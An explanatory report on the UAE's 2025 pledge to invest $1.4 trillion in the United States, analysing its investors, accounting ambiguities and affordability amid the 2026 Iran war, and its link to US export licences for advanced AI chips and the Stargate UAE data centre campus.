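# The UAE's 2025 pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States

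## What did the UAE promise, and who would invest the money?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf. Abu Dhabi, the largest, holds most of the country's oil and owns some of the world's biggest state investment funds. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE had committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States, centred on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. That would average $140 billion a year. Two months later the two governments linked the framework to an agreement on Emirati access to advanced American AI chips.

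### The March 2025 announcement

The pledge followed a visit to Washington by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Tahnoon met President Donald Trump in the Oval Office on 18 March 2025, then had dinner with Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet members. The delegation included the heads of the UAE's main sovereign wealth funds, state-owned funds that invest a country's savings. According to Semafor, Tahnoon also met Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock.

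Trump had already sought a sum of similar size from Saudi Arabia. In January he asked it to spend more than $1 trillion in the US economy over four years, including purchases of military equipment.

On 21 March the White House, in *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025), wrote that the UAE had "proudly committed" to an American "investment framework" worth $1.4 trillion over ten years. The framework would "substantially increase the UAE's existing investments in the U.S. economy". After the words "In addition" came five projects:

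- **AI Infrastructure Partnership**, a group of investors in data centres and their power supply: up to $100 billion from all sources.
- **ADQ and Energy Capital Partners**, energy infrastructure and data centres: $25 billion.
- **XRG**, an investment in the NextDecade gas export plant in Texas: no sum given.
- **ADQ and Orion Resource Partners**, critical minerals: $1.2 billion.
- **Emirates Global Aluminium**, a new US aluminium smelter: no sum given in March, $4 billion by May.

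The phrase "in addition" doesn't make clear whether the five projects are part of the $1.4 trillion or come on top of it. Reuters, in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, treated them as part of the framework, and Emirati sites have since done the same with several of them. Reuters also reported that the White House had not outlined how the investments would reach $1.4 trillion. It said only the smelter appeared to be fully new, though the company told Reuters it had hoped for several years to have a US smelter.

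The three sums in the March statement add up to $126.2 billion, or 9% of the $1.4 trillion, and much of that would not be Emirati money. BlackRock, Microsoft, the fund manager Global Infrastructure Partners and Abu Dhabi's MGX had launched the AI partnership in September 2024. They hoped to raise an initial $30 billion from investors and to reach $100 billion with borrowing, according to *UAE-US*, a page on UAE USA United's website, which promotes relations between the two countries.

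The $25 billion energy venture is a 50-50 partnership with an American firm. Energy Capital Partners (2025) put the partners' combined initial contribution at $5 billion and noted that some of the capital might go to other countries. The minerals venture has a weaker connection to the United States. ADQ (2025) had announced it in January as an Abu Dhabi-based company that would focus first on Africa, Asia and Latin America. XRG's parent company had taken the 11.7% stake in the Texas gas plant in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

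### The investors

Neither government has published a breakdown of the $1.4 trillion by investor. In *UAE-US* (2025), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only that the money would come "through the UAE's investment institutions". In June 2026, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) credited a handful of Abu Dhabi organisations with the investment so far. The emirate's government owns most of them.

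The largest is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which invests the emirate's surplus wealth abroad and has about $1 trillion in assets. Its American deals include buying a $500 million minority stake in the power company AlphaGen in January 2025.

Mubadala is smaller and more likely to take large stakes in companies. For instance, it owns most of the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The fund had $385 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala's assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026). North America accounted for 44% of that, or roughly $170 billion. Private equity, meaning stakes in companies that are mostly not publicly traded, made up 42% of the portfolio.

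In January 2026 Abu Dhabi merged ADQ, the Emirati partner in two of the five March projects, into a new fund called L'imad, as Semafor reported in *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). ADQ had $263 billion in assets, including infrastructure, food, health and transport companies, among them Etihad Airways. L'imad also takes over the venture with Energy Capital Partners, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026). The merger moved these assets from one senior member of the ruling family, Tahnoon, who had chaired ADQ, to another, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, who chairs L'imad. Tahnoon still chairs ADIA and MGX.

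Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 set up MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment company, in 2024. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and in January 2025 it pledged $7 billion to Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The main energy investor is XRG, the international arm of the state oil company ADNOC. ADNOC launched XRG in November 2024 with $80 billion of assets to work in gas, chemicals, energy infrastructure and low-carbon projects. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has described XRG's strategy as buying, building and running businesses instead of investing passively, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises*.

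It is less clear whether private Emirati companies count towards the pledge. DAMAC, a Dubai property developer, announced a plan to invest $20 billion in American data centres in January 2025, two months before the pledge. UAE USA United presents that plan as part of the wider partnership but does not list it under the framework.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have overall charge of the pledge. Al Mubarak runs Mubadala and chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, an Abu Dhabi government body.

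### What "investment" can mean

Official statistics separate two kinds of cross-border investment. Foreign direct investment (FDI) is ownership of at least 10% of the voting rights in a foreign business, plus the related financing. Portfolio investment, which FDI figures exclude, is a holding of shares or bonds too small to give the investor influence over the business. The statistics also distinguish a stock, which is what an investor owns at one date, from a flow, which is what the investor adds or earns over a period.

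Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund pays $1 billion for 20% of a Texas power company and another $1 billion for 1% of a large chipmaker. The first purchase is a $1 billion flow of FDI, and the second is portfolio investment. The next year, the fund buys nothing, but the power company's shares rise 10%. Leaving aside reinvested profits, the FDI flow for that year is zero, while the FDI stock at market prices has grown to $1.1 billion. If an Emirati airline then buys a Boeing jet, these figures don't change, because the jet is an American export.

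These differences are large enough to explain why official figures for the UAE's existing investments seem impossible to reconcile. The UAE Embassy puts the country's "total direct investment" in the United States at more than $1 trillion. In May 2025, the White House put the UAE's FDI at $35 billion for 2023. Unless American statistics miss almost all of the UAE's direct investment, the embassy cannot be using the term in its statistical sense. Its figure probably includes portfolio holdings and may include trade, since UAE USA United attributes the same $1 trillion to investments in companies plus "significant purchases of products and services".

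UAE USA United then adds the new $1.4 trillion to the old $1 trillion to get $2.4 trillion of "total UAE investment". This makes sense only if both figures measure asset holdings. Past purchases of aircraft and services can't be counted as holdings because they leave the UAE with no asset in the United States.

Energy is the only sector with its own target, and it raises a similar problem. On 16 May 2025 Sultan Al Jaber, who heads ADNOC, told Trump that current investments stood at $70 billion and added, "We committed $370 billion over the next 10 years" (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks During a Tour of the U.S.-U.A.E. Investment Exhibit*, 2025). That would bring energy investments to $440 billion by 2035, which The National described as part of the $1.4 trillion pledge (*UAE to increase US energy investments to $440bn by 2035*, 2025). The $370 billion increase would make up about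 26% of the pledge.

However, *UAE to boost energy investments in US to $440bn by 2035* (Arab News, 2025) reports the $70 billion and the $440 billion as "enterprise value", a measure of what a whole business is worth at a given time, including its debt. Enterprise value can rise because the owners put in cash, but also because the businesses borrow or become more valuable, so a $370 billion increase does not necessarily mean that $370 billion leaves Abu Dhabi.

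### Do purchases count?

The March statement mentions only investment, but Emirati descriptions have often been broader. UAE USA United calls the arrangement a "Strategic 10-year Investment and Trade Framework", and its list of "specific, strategic investments" includes Etihad's $14.5 billion order for 28 Boeing aircraft. UAE Preferred, in *UAE's 10-year, $1.4 Trillion Investment Framework with the US*, lists the same order first among the key projects. In a letter to American businesses in March 2026, Al Otaiba wrote of an "investment and economic framework".

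The US-UAE Business Council, an association that promotes commerce between the two countries, has been the most explicit about what the framework covers. Its *Delivering on Promises* (2026) describes the framework as applying "in the United States and in purchases from the United States", but elsewhere refers to the investment framework "as well as" the UAE's procurement commitments, as if purchases were a separate promise. The UAE's investment ministry has called the framework a "bilateral investment framework", according to Zawya (2026). Read literally, that could also include American money going to the UAE.

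Whether purchases of American goods count towards the pledge affects how much new investment it requires. Emirati airlines ordered $65.5 billion of Boeing aircraft in 2025, equal to almost 5% of the ten-year total. American goods exports to the UAE came to $31.4 billion that year. If all such exports counted and stayed at that level, they would total $314 billion over a decade, or 22% of the pledge, without any new investment. Neither government has claimed that all trade counts, but the Emirati sites count at least some aircraft orders towards the $1.4 trillion, although such orders are not investment in the United States under either statistical definition.

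### The $200 billion of May 2025

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on 15 and 16 May 2025, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*, a fact sheet that announced more than $200 billion of commercial deals. Not all of this money was meant for the United States. The largest deal with a stated value, at $60 billion, was an oil and gas partnership between ADNOC and three American companies. The UAE Embassy, in *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and US President participate* (2025), described it as up to $60 billion of American investment in Emirati energy projects.

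The other deals with stated values in the fact sheet were Etihad's $14.5 billion aircraft order and the $4 billion smelter, now planned for Oklahoma. Together with the oil and gas partnership, they total $78.5 billion. Of the three, only the smelter is an Emirati investment in the United States, and it had already appeared in the March statement. The fact sheet also includes a forecast that a cloud-computing project will add $181 billion to the UAE's own digital economy by 2033, but it is unclear whether the White House counted this economic benefit in the $200 billion. The fact sheet describes its list as only a few of the deals, so unlisted ones may account for the rest of the $200 billion.

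It is also unclear how much of the $200 billion is additional to the $1.4 trillion. The White House wrote that the new deals "build on" the March commitment, which suggests an addition. It also claimed over $2 trillion of agreements for the whole Gulf tour, and the $200 billion from the UAE, $600 billion from Saudi Arabia and $1.2 trillion from Qatar add up to $2 trillion without the earlier $1.4 trillion. But the smelter appears in both announcements, and UAE USA United lists the Etihad order under the $1.4 trillion. The two totals overlap by an unknown amount, so adding them to get $1.6 trillion would count some projects twice.

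### Is there a binding text?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public text of the framework, no yearly schedule and no list of what qualifies. There is also no public evidence of a legal obligation, such as a treaty, a contract between the governments or a penalty for falling short. The White House wrote that the UAE had "committed", while the Emirati foreign ministry referred to "plans to invest".

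The closest thing to an official text is *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a short summary of the May 2025 AI agreement from the Emirati state news agency, WAM. It provides for a joint working group within 30 days and for easier entry of Emirati funds into the United States, but gives no investment total or timetable. There may be another document, since the embassy's June 2026 account refers to a "UAE-US economic framework" agreed in Abu Dhabi on 16 May 2025, eight weeks after the White House announced the $1.4 trillion.

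Some internal targets evidently exist. According to the same account, Al Mubarak and Lutnick had reviewed a progress report that put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". Ambassador Al Otaiba repeated in an October 2026 letter that the UAE was ahead but, as EconoTimes (2026) noted, gave neither the targets nor an itemised total.

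## Can the UAE afford $1.4 trillion?

The UAE could not pay $1.4 trillion in new cash out of its yearly income, even if it stopped investing everywhere else. It could plausibly add that much to its American holdings over ten years if rising asset values, borrowing and partners' money all count toward the pledge, but neither government has said whether they do.

### The comparison with GDP

The business news site AGBI put the UAE's annual gross domestic product (GDP) at $514 billion in *UAE's $1.4trn US pledge is political positioning, experts say*, published in the week after the announcement. The pledge is about 2.7 times that amount, and its average of $140 billion a year is about 27% of GDP. A former International Monetary Fund official told AGBI that Saudi Arabia's pledge of $600 billion over four years came to 14% of Saudi GDP a year.

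Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London think tank, called investment on the scale of the UAE's pledge "not viable". He thought the exact number mattered less than the signal that the UAE preferred the United States to China, Russia and India as a strategic partner. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates called the pledge "ambitious yet viable" with both public and private funds, provided the execution was "seamless".

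More recent GDP figures make the pledge look slightly smaller. The IMF's yearly review of the economy, *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), estimated GDP at $552 billion for 2024 and projected $569 billion for 2025, $601 billion for 2026 and $765 billion for 2030. The pledge is 2.5 times the 2025 figure. Its yearly average of $140 billion is 25% of projected GDP for 2025 and would be 18% in 2030. The IMF made these projections before the 2026 Iran war.

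The multiple of 2.7 exaggerates the burden because it compares ten years of investment with one year of production. The yearly percentage is a fairer measure, but still a rough one. The UAE could never invest all of its GDP abroad, because its households, companies and governments need most of it at home, but it can invest existing savings as well as income.

The current account surplus gives a better idea of how much new money the UAE has. It is what a country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out, and it is roughly how much the country can add to its net foreign wealth each year, apart from rises in asset prices. The IMF expected surpluses averaging $73 billion a year from 2025 to 2030. Even if the UAE put all of that into the United States, it would cover only about half of the $140 billion a year that the pledge would require on average over ten years.

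The UAE can invest more than its surplus because foreigners also put money into the UAE. The IMF projected that Emirati direct and portfolio investment in all foreign countries would average $126 billion a year over the same six years, less than the $140 billion a year that the pledge implies for the United States alone. The IMF mentioned the pledge in the review but projected only a gradual rise in direct investment abroad, from $57 billion in 2025 to $74 billion in 2030. The 2024 figure was higher, at $77 billion, partly because ADQ invested $24 billion in Egypt that year.

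These projections don't rule out the pledge. They measure net additions to foreign assets, so they would not show a fund selling European shares to buy American ones. They also leave out gains in the value of what the funds already own.

### What the sovereign wealth funds own

The three largest Abu Dhabi funds with published or widely reported totals have about $1.65 trillion between them:

| Fund | Total assets | Holdings in the United States |
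|---|---|---|
| ADIA | About $1 trillion | Just over half, or roughly $500 billion |
| Mubadala | $385 billion at the end of 2025 | 44% in North America, or roughly $170 billion |
| L'imad | $263 billion taken over from ADQ in January 2026 | No public total |

XRG's initial assets add $80 billion. There appears to be no official total for MGX. Ambassador Al Otaiba has put the total for all the country's sovereign wealth funds at more than $2 trillion, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE’s $1.4T US Investment Accelerating, Says Ambassador Al Otaiba*. That figure presumably includes smaller funds and those of other emirates.

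Although $2 trillion is more than the $1.4 trillion pledged, ADIA and Mubadala already have about $670 billion in North America, nearly all of it presumably in the United States, and roughly $715 billion elsewhere. If they sold all their assets elsewhere and moved the proceeds to the United States, they would cover only about half of the pledge, and Abu Dhabi would have almost all its savings in one foreign country.

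Much of the rest is hard to sell. To raise cash from L'imad, Abu Dhabi would have to give up some control of companies that provide basic services at home. Mubadala's private equity is slow to sell because finding a buyer for a large stake in an unlisted company can take months or years. A seller in a hurry usually has to accept a lower price.

Shares and bonds are easier to sell. AGBI reported that portfolio holdings make up about 72% of the overseas investments of Emirati sovereign wealth funds. However, many of these holdings are already American. If ADIA sold $10 billion of American shares to buy a Texas power company, Emirati FDI would rise by $10 billion, but the total amount of Emirati money in the United States would stay the same. Such a switch might still count towards the pledge, and might even suit the Trump administration, which favours factories and power plants over shareholdings.

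### From $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion

UAE USA United expects the pledge to increase the UAE's existing $1 trillion of investment in the United States to $2.4 trillion. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* that the UAE was still citing the $1 trillion figure at a forum in New York in November 2026.

Suppose the whole $1 trillion consists of assets, not past purchases. These assets would have to grow by about 9.1% a year to reach $2.4 trillion in ten years. If they earned 7% a year and the owners reinvested all the earnings, they would grow to $1.97 trillion without any new money from Abu Dhabi. The gain of about $970 billion would make up 69% of the pledge. The UAE could then reach $2.4 trillion by adding about $31 billion a year, assuming the new money also earned 7%.

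The result depends on the assumed rate of return and starting assets. With returns of 5%, the existing assets would gain about $630 billion, and the UAE would have to add $61 billion a year. If the UAE started with only the $670 billion that ADIA and Mubadala appear to hold, it would need about $54 billion a year of new money to increase its holdings by $1.4 trillion, even with returns of 7%.

If gains do not count towards the pledge, the UAE has to find the full $140 billion every year. Its American holdings would then reach about $3.9 trillion, again assuming returns of 7%, far above the $2.4 trillion that UAE USA United expects. That figure makes sense only if gains count or if it is simply the sum of $1.4 trillion and $1 trillion, with returns ignored. The second explanation seems more likely because the sum is so simple.

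The difference also matters to the United States. Reinvested profits can pay for new factories, but a rise in the price of shares ADIA already owns does not fund anything new. A pledge that counted such gains would be much easier to keep, since a decade of strong stock market returns could deliver most of it.

### Borrowing and partners' money

In January 2026, Auclair and Mazarei, economists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, published *The America First investment pledges*, a study of more than $5 trillion in pledges that Trump had obtained from American trading partners. They concluded that much about the pledges "remains unclear or aspirational".

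According to the Daily Herald's *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*, they judged that Saudi Arabia could meet its targets "with some difficulty", while the UAE and Qatar would find it even harder and might have to borrow. They also noted that the Gulf commitments are nonbinding and that actual investment could fall well below the amounts pledged. Their ranking is consistent with the size of the pledges relative to GDP, since the UAE's yearly burden is about twice Saudi Arabia's. The UAE's pledge averages almost as much per year as the $151 billion of FDI that the United States received from all countries in 2024.

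The UAE has room to borrow. The IMF projected government debt of 34.5% of GDP for 2025, or about $196 billion, and Al Otaiba has pointed to the country's AA credit rating, which helps it borrow cheaply. But government borrowing could cover only a modest part of the pledge. If the government borrowed half of the $1.4 trillion, its debt would rise to almost $900 billion, more than the IMF's forecast for GDP in 2030.

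The funds' companies and projects are more likely to do most of the borrowing, with data centres or power plants as security. If investors provided $30 billion of every $100 billion spent, as in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, the whole framework would require $420 billion from them over ten years, or $42 billion a year. Some of that would come from American partners.

This would make the pledge affordable, but it would also make the Emirati contribution hard to identify. MGX's $7 billion for Stargate, for example, is a small part of the $500 billion that the project's partners intended to invest over four years. Crediting the UAE with the entire project would fulfil more than a third of the pledge, although MGX's contribution equals only 0.5% of the pledge. The White House has not counted Stargate this way, but its March 2025 statement listed the AI partnership at its full $100 billion.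 Steptoe, an American law firm, has observed that the Gulf packages use a broader definition of "investment" than other countries' pledges.

### The Iran war, Hormuz and OPEC

The 2026 war with Iran hit the UAE's economy soon after these assessments. Iran attacked the country repeatedly, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main export route for Gulf oil and gas, stopped for long periods.

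Before the war, the IMF expected the Emirati economy to grow by 5.0% in 2026. It later forecast a contraction, then in November raised its projection to 0.2% growth (Rahman, *IMF puts UAE back into growth territory for 2026*, 2026; TradeArabia, *UAE real GDP growth projected at 0.2% in 2026*, 2026). The World Bank forecast a 1.6% contraction (Gokulan, *UAE economy poised for ‘counterattack’ with 9.5% growth forecast in 2027*).

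Several neighbours have suffered much more. In October the IMF projected that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7% and Qatar's by 15.6%, according to IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). The UAE has a more diversified economy and can send some of its oil by pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the Strait of Hormuz, which probably explains part of the difference.

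The damage may be temporary. The IMF expects growth of 7.3% in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *«صندوق النقد» يؤكد قوة اقتصاد الإمارات وصلابة منظومتها المالية والمصرفية* (2026). Together, its new forecasts would leave the economy 7.5% larger in 2027 than in 2025, down from 9.9% in its pre-war projections, which is a small loss for a ten-year pledge.

But the recovery depends on the strait reopening. In its October forecasts, the IMF assumed that the strait would begin to reopen in March 2027 and approach normal conditions by October 2027, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). The IMF had already pushed back its expected reopening date once. In mid-November, TradeArabia reported an attack on a ship belonging to ADNOC's logistics company as it crossed the strait.

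The war restricts the UAE's oil exports but raises the price of each barrel sold. In July the IMF still expected a government budget surplus for 2026, though a narrower one, according to Nukta's *IMF sees UAE economy rebounding in 2027 despite regional conflict*. High oil prices and early dividend payments were making up for weaker revenue from other sources. The early dividends can't be paid again next year, and they may leave state companies with less to invest.

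Even without the war, the budget surplus the IMF had projected for 2026, about $28 billion, would have covered only a fifth of the pledge's yearly average. The greater risk to the pledge is that the UAE will need its savings at home. The IMF regards the country's low debt and large reserves as protection in case the war drags on, but money Abu Dhabi spends on supporting the economy can't also go to American data centres. So far there is little sign of this happening. In November, the IMF still expected public finances and foreign reserves to remain strong, as Al Bayan reported.

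The UAE could earn more from oil because it left OPEC, which limits its members' production, in 2026. Semafor noted that it could reinvest the extra income abroad, including in the United States. At the $66 a barrel that the IMF projected before the war, an extra million barrels a day would earn about $24 billion a year before costs, or 17% of the pledge's average of $140 billion a year. However, the extra oil would tend to push down prices, and the UAE may be unable to export much of it until the strait reopens.

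"Our $1.4 trillion commitment is firm," Ambassador Al Otaiba wrote in the Wall Street Journal during the Iranian attacks, according to UAE Preferred. In October 2026 he again described continued investment despite the conflict, according to *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026). The funds' size and the country's credit rating make it credible that the UAE can keep investing through the war, but they don't show where $140 billion a year of new money would come from.

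## How is the pledge tied to exports of AI chips?

The UAE needs Washington's permission to buy advanced American AI chips, and in May 2025 it promised to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. The US government could therefore hold back chips until investment plans appeared, a form of pressure it lacks for the rest of the $1.4 trillion. That pressure has been weaker since July 2026, when the main buyers in the UAE stopped needing a licence for each purchase.

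### Why the UAE needed permission

An export licence is a government permit to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to grant licences for AI chips. It can refuse a licence, limit the number of chips or attach security conditions.

In late 2023 the Biden administration tightened export controls, effectively stopping sales of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Both countries had close ties with Chinese technology firms, and US officials feared the chips would end up helping China. A buyer could ship them to China, or a Chinese company could rent computing power in an Emirati data centre over the internet.

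G42 caused particular concern because it had worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei. It later removed its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

Biden's officials also designed a worldwide system that capped chip sales to many countries, including the UAE. On 13 May 2025, two days before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce this system. But the older licence requirement remained, so the UAE still needed approval for its purchases.

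### The May 2025 AI agreement

During the visit, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which will start with a 1-gigawatt data centre. One gigawatt can power about a million American homes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States. G42 is building the campus, and its partners in the first phase, called Stargate UAE, include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

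The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, according to the Bloomberg report *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), published by NDTV. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. Before Trump's trip, the United States had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 a year.

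In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) described a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, checks by outside firms and oversight by both governments.

According to the White House, the UAE also committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The White House wrote that the AI agreement "supports" the $1.4 trillion, which suggests that these matching investments count towards it. Bloomberg instead reported that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. That would require less money, because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Neither description includes a deadline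 or the amount of credit the UAE gets for a data centre that it only partly finances.

### What matching 5 gigawatts would cost

The research group Epoch AI estimates the cost of large data centres from satellite images, company statements and other public information. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of the first gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts in the United States would cost $189.5 billion, or 13.5% of the $1.4 trillion pledge.

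The Abu Dhabi price is a reasonable guide to American costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre and sells for similar prices around the world.

Other estimates put the cost of five gigawatts at about 11% to 17% of the pledge. Reuters has put the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, and at that rate five would cost $150 billion. Foxconn, which makes AI servers, expects data centres with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Five gigawatts would then cost up to $235 billion.

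Some of this difference may come from which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's figure of $37.9 billion per gigawatt counts only the power for the computers, while cooling and other equipment typically add about 30% to a site's power needs. If the 5 gigawatts cover the whole campus, it will be able to power fewer computers and will cost less.

Matching the chips dollar for dollar would also cost less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that American data centres typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For 5 gigawatts, matching the full cost would take $220 billion, and matching the hardware alone would take $150 billion.

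Not all of this has to be Emirati money. The AI Infrastructure Partnership hoped to borrow 70% of its funding. If lenders provided the same share of the $189.5 billion, investors would need to provide about $57 billion, or 4% of the pledge.

The matching commitment also grows only as fast as the UAE's own data centres. Matching the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would require about $7.6 billion of American data centres, based on Epoch AI's cost figure, which is 0.5% of the pledge.

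### The approvals, October 2025 to May 2026

A few weeks after Trump's visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres and the cloud services. The first licences for Nvidia AI chips for the UAE since Trump's return to office followed that approach. By early October 2025, BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of the chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42.

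According to NDTV, a US official said the licences came after the UAE had made "concrete plans" to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States. The official would not give the value of the chips or the investment. The timing of further licences would depend partly on the UAE's investment plans. This is the clearest evidence that Washington used chips to obtain investment, but it comes from an unnamed official and concerns plans, not money spent.

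On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received the same allowance. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre.

G42 was approved for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that it was supposed to receive. At Just Security's ratio of chips to power, the full allowance of 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres annually. Matching that capacity in the United States would cost around $54 billion a year, or 39% of the pledge's yearly average, for the three and a half years it would take to fill the 5-gigawatt campus. The approvals in 2025 were far too small to require investment on that scale.

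Delivery took several more months. In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy did not say how many chips had arrived.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

In July the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category of countries with easier access to sensitive American goods. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

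Just Security described the change as giving the UAE "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. The text of the rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, is narrower. Sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE still require a licence unless the final recipient and all end users are government agencies or companies on an approved list:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
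|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its computing arm, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Just Security's description is mostly accurate, though, for the buyers that matter most to the campus. G42 and the American companies can import chips without applying for each sale, and the rule doesn't limit how many they can import each year.

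The rule also doesn't make their access conditional on investment in the United States. BIS said in its press release that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including the matching commitment, but gave no amounts or dates. In the rule, BIS put Emirati "foreign direct investment" in the United States at over $1 trillion, which matches the embassy's figure but is far above the official FDI statistics.

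The U.S. government's main remaining leverage over G42 is the expiry date of the company's listing. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), noted that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or having mostly American owners. Just Security mentioned a reported Emirati promise that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

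In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment. Becoming an American company might not be enough by itself, because the two companies' approval expires automatically under the regulation unless BIS issues a further notice.

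Either option could complicate the accounting for the $1.4 trillion. If American companies bought most of G42 from its Emirati owners, money would flow from the United States to the UAE. If G42 became an American company in which Emiratis kept a large minority stake, that stake could count as Emirati FDI in the United States, even though it would not fund any American data centres.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decides whether to add a company to the approved list, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. He also has a leading role in the investment pledge. The rule doesn't require him to link the two, but he could still use one to advance the other.

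### The campus in late 2026

The campus is behind the schedule given in the most optimistic official claims. In May 2025 Al Otaiba wrote that 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. The embassy later raised this figure to 500 megawatts, but in September 2026 Reuters reported that only the first 200 were due that year. On 23 November Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE as under construction and projected it would reach 1 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2028. Part of a site can operate during construction, but there appears to be no public confirmation that the first 200 megawatts are running.

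The Iran war has also changed the plans for the other 4 gigawatts. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the design, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project will probably become a network of data centres around the country, some of them underground, instead of one campus of 10 square miles. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

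Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The war may also make building in the UAE less profitable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a 100-megawatt data centre took 22 months on average to build there before the war, against 24 in the United States. A Just Security article, two of whose authors worked on the same economic model, calculated that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance would probably push returns below American levels. If the UAE therefore builds less at home, it will also have less to match in the United States.

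### The security objections

Critics inside the Trump administration argued that the agreement lacked detailed security conditions and that the United States got too little in return for raising the planned allowance to 500,000 chips. Some officials and members of Congress also objected to building such a large site abroad, in a country with close business ties to China.

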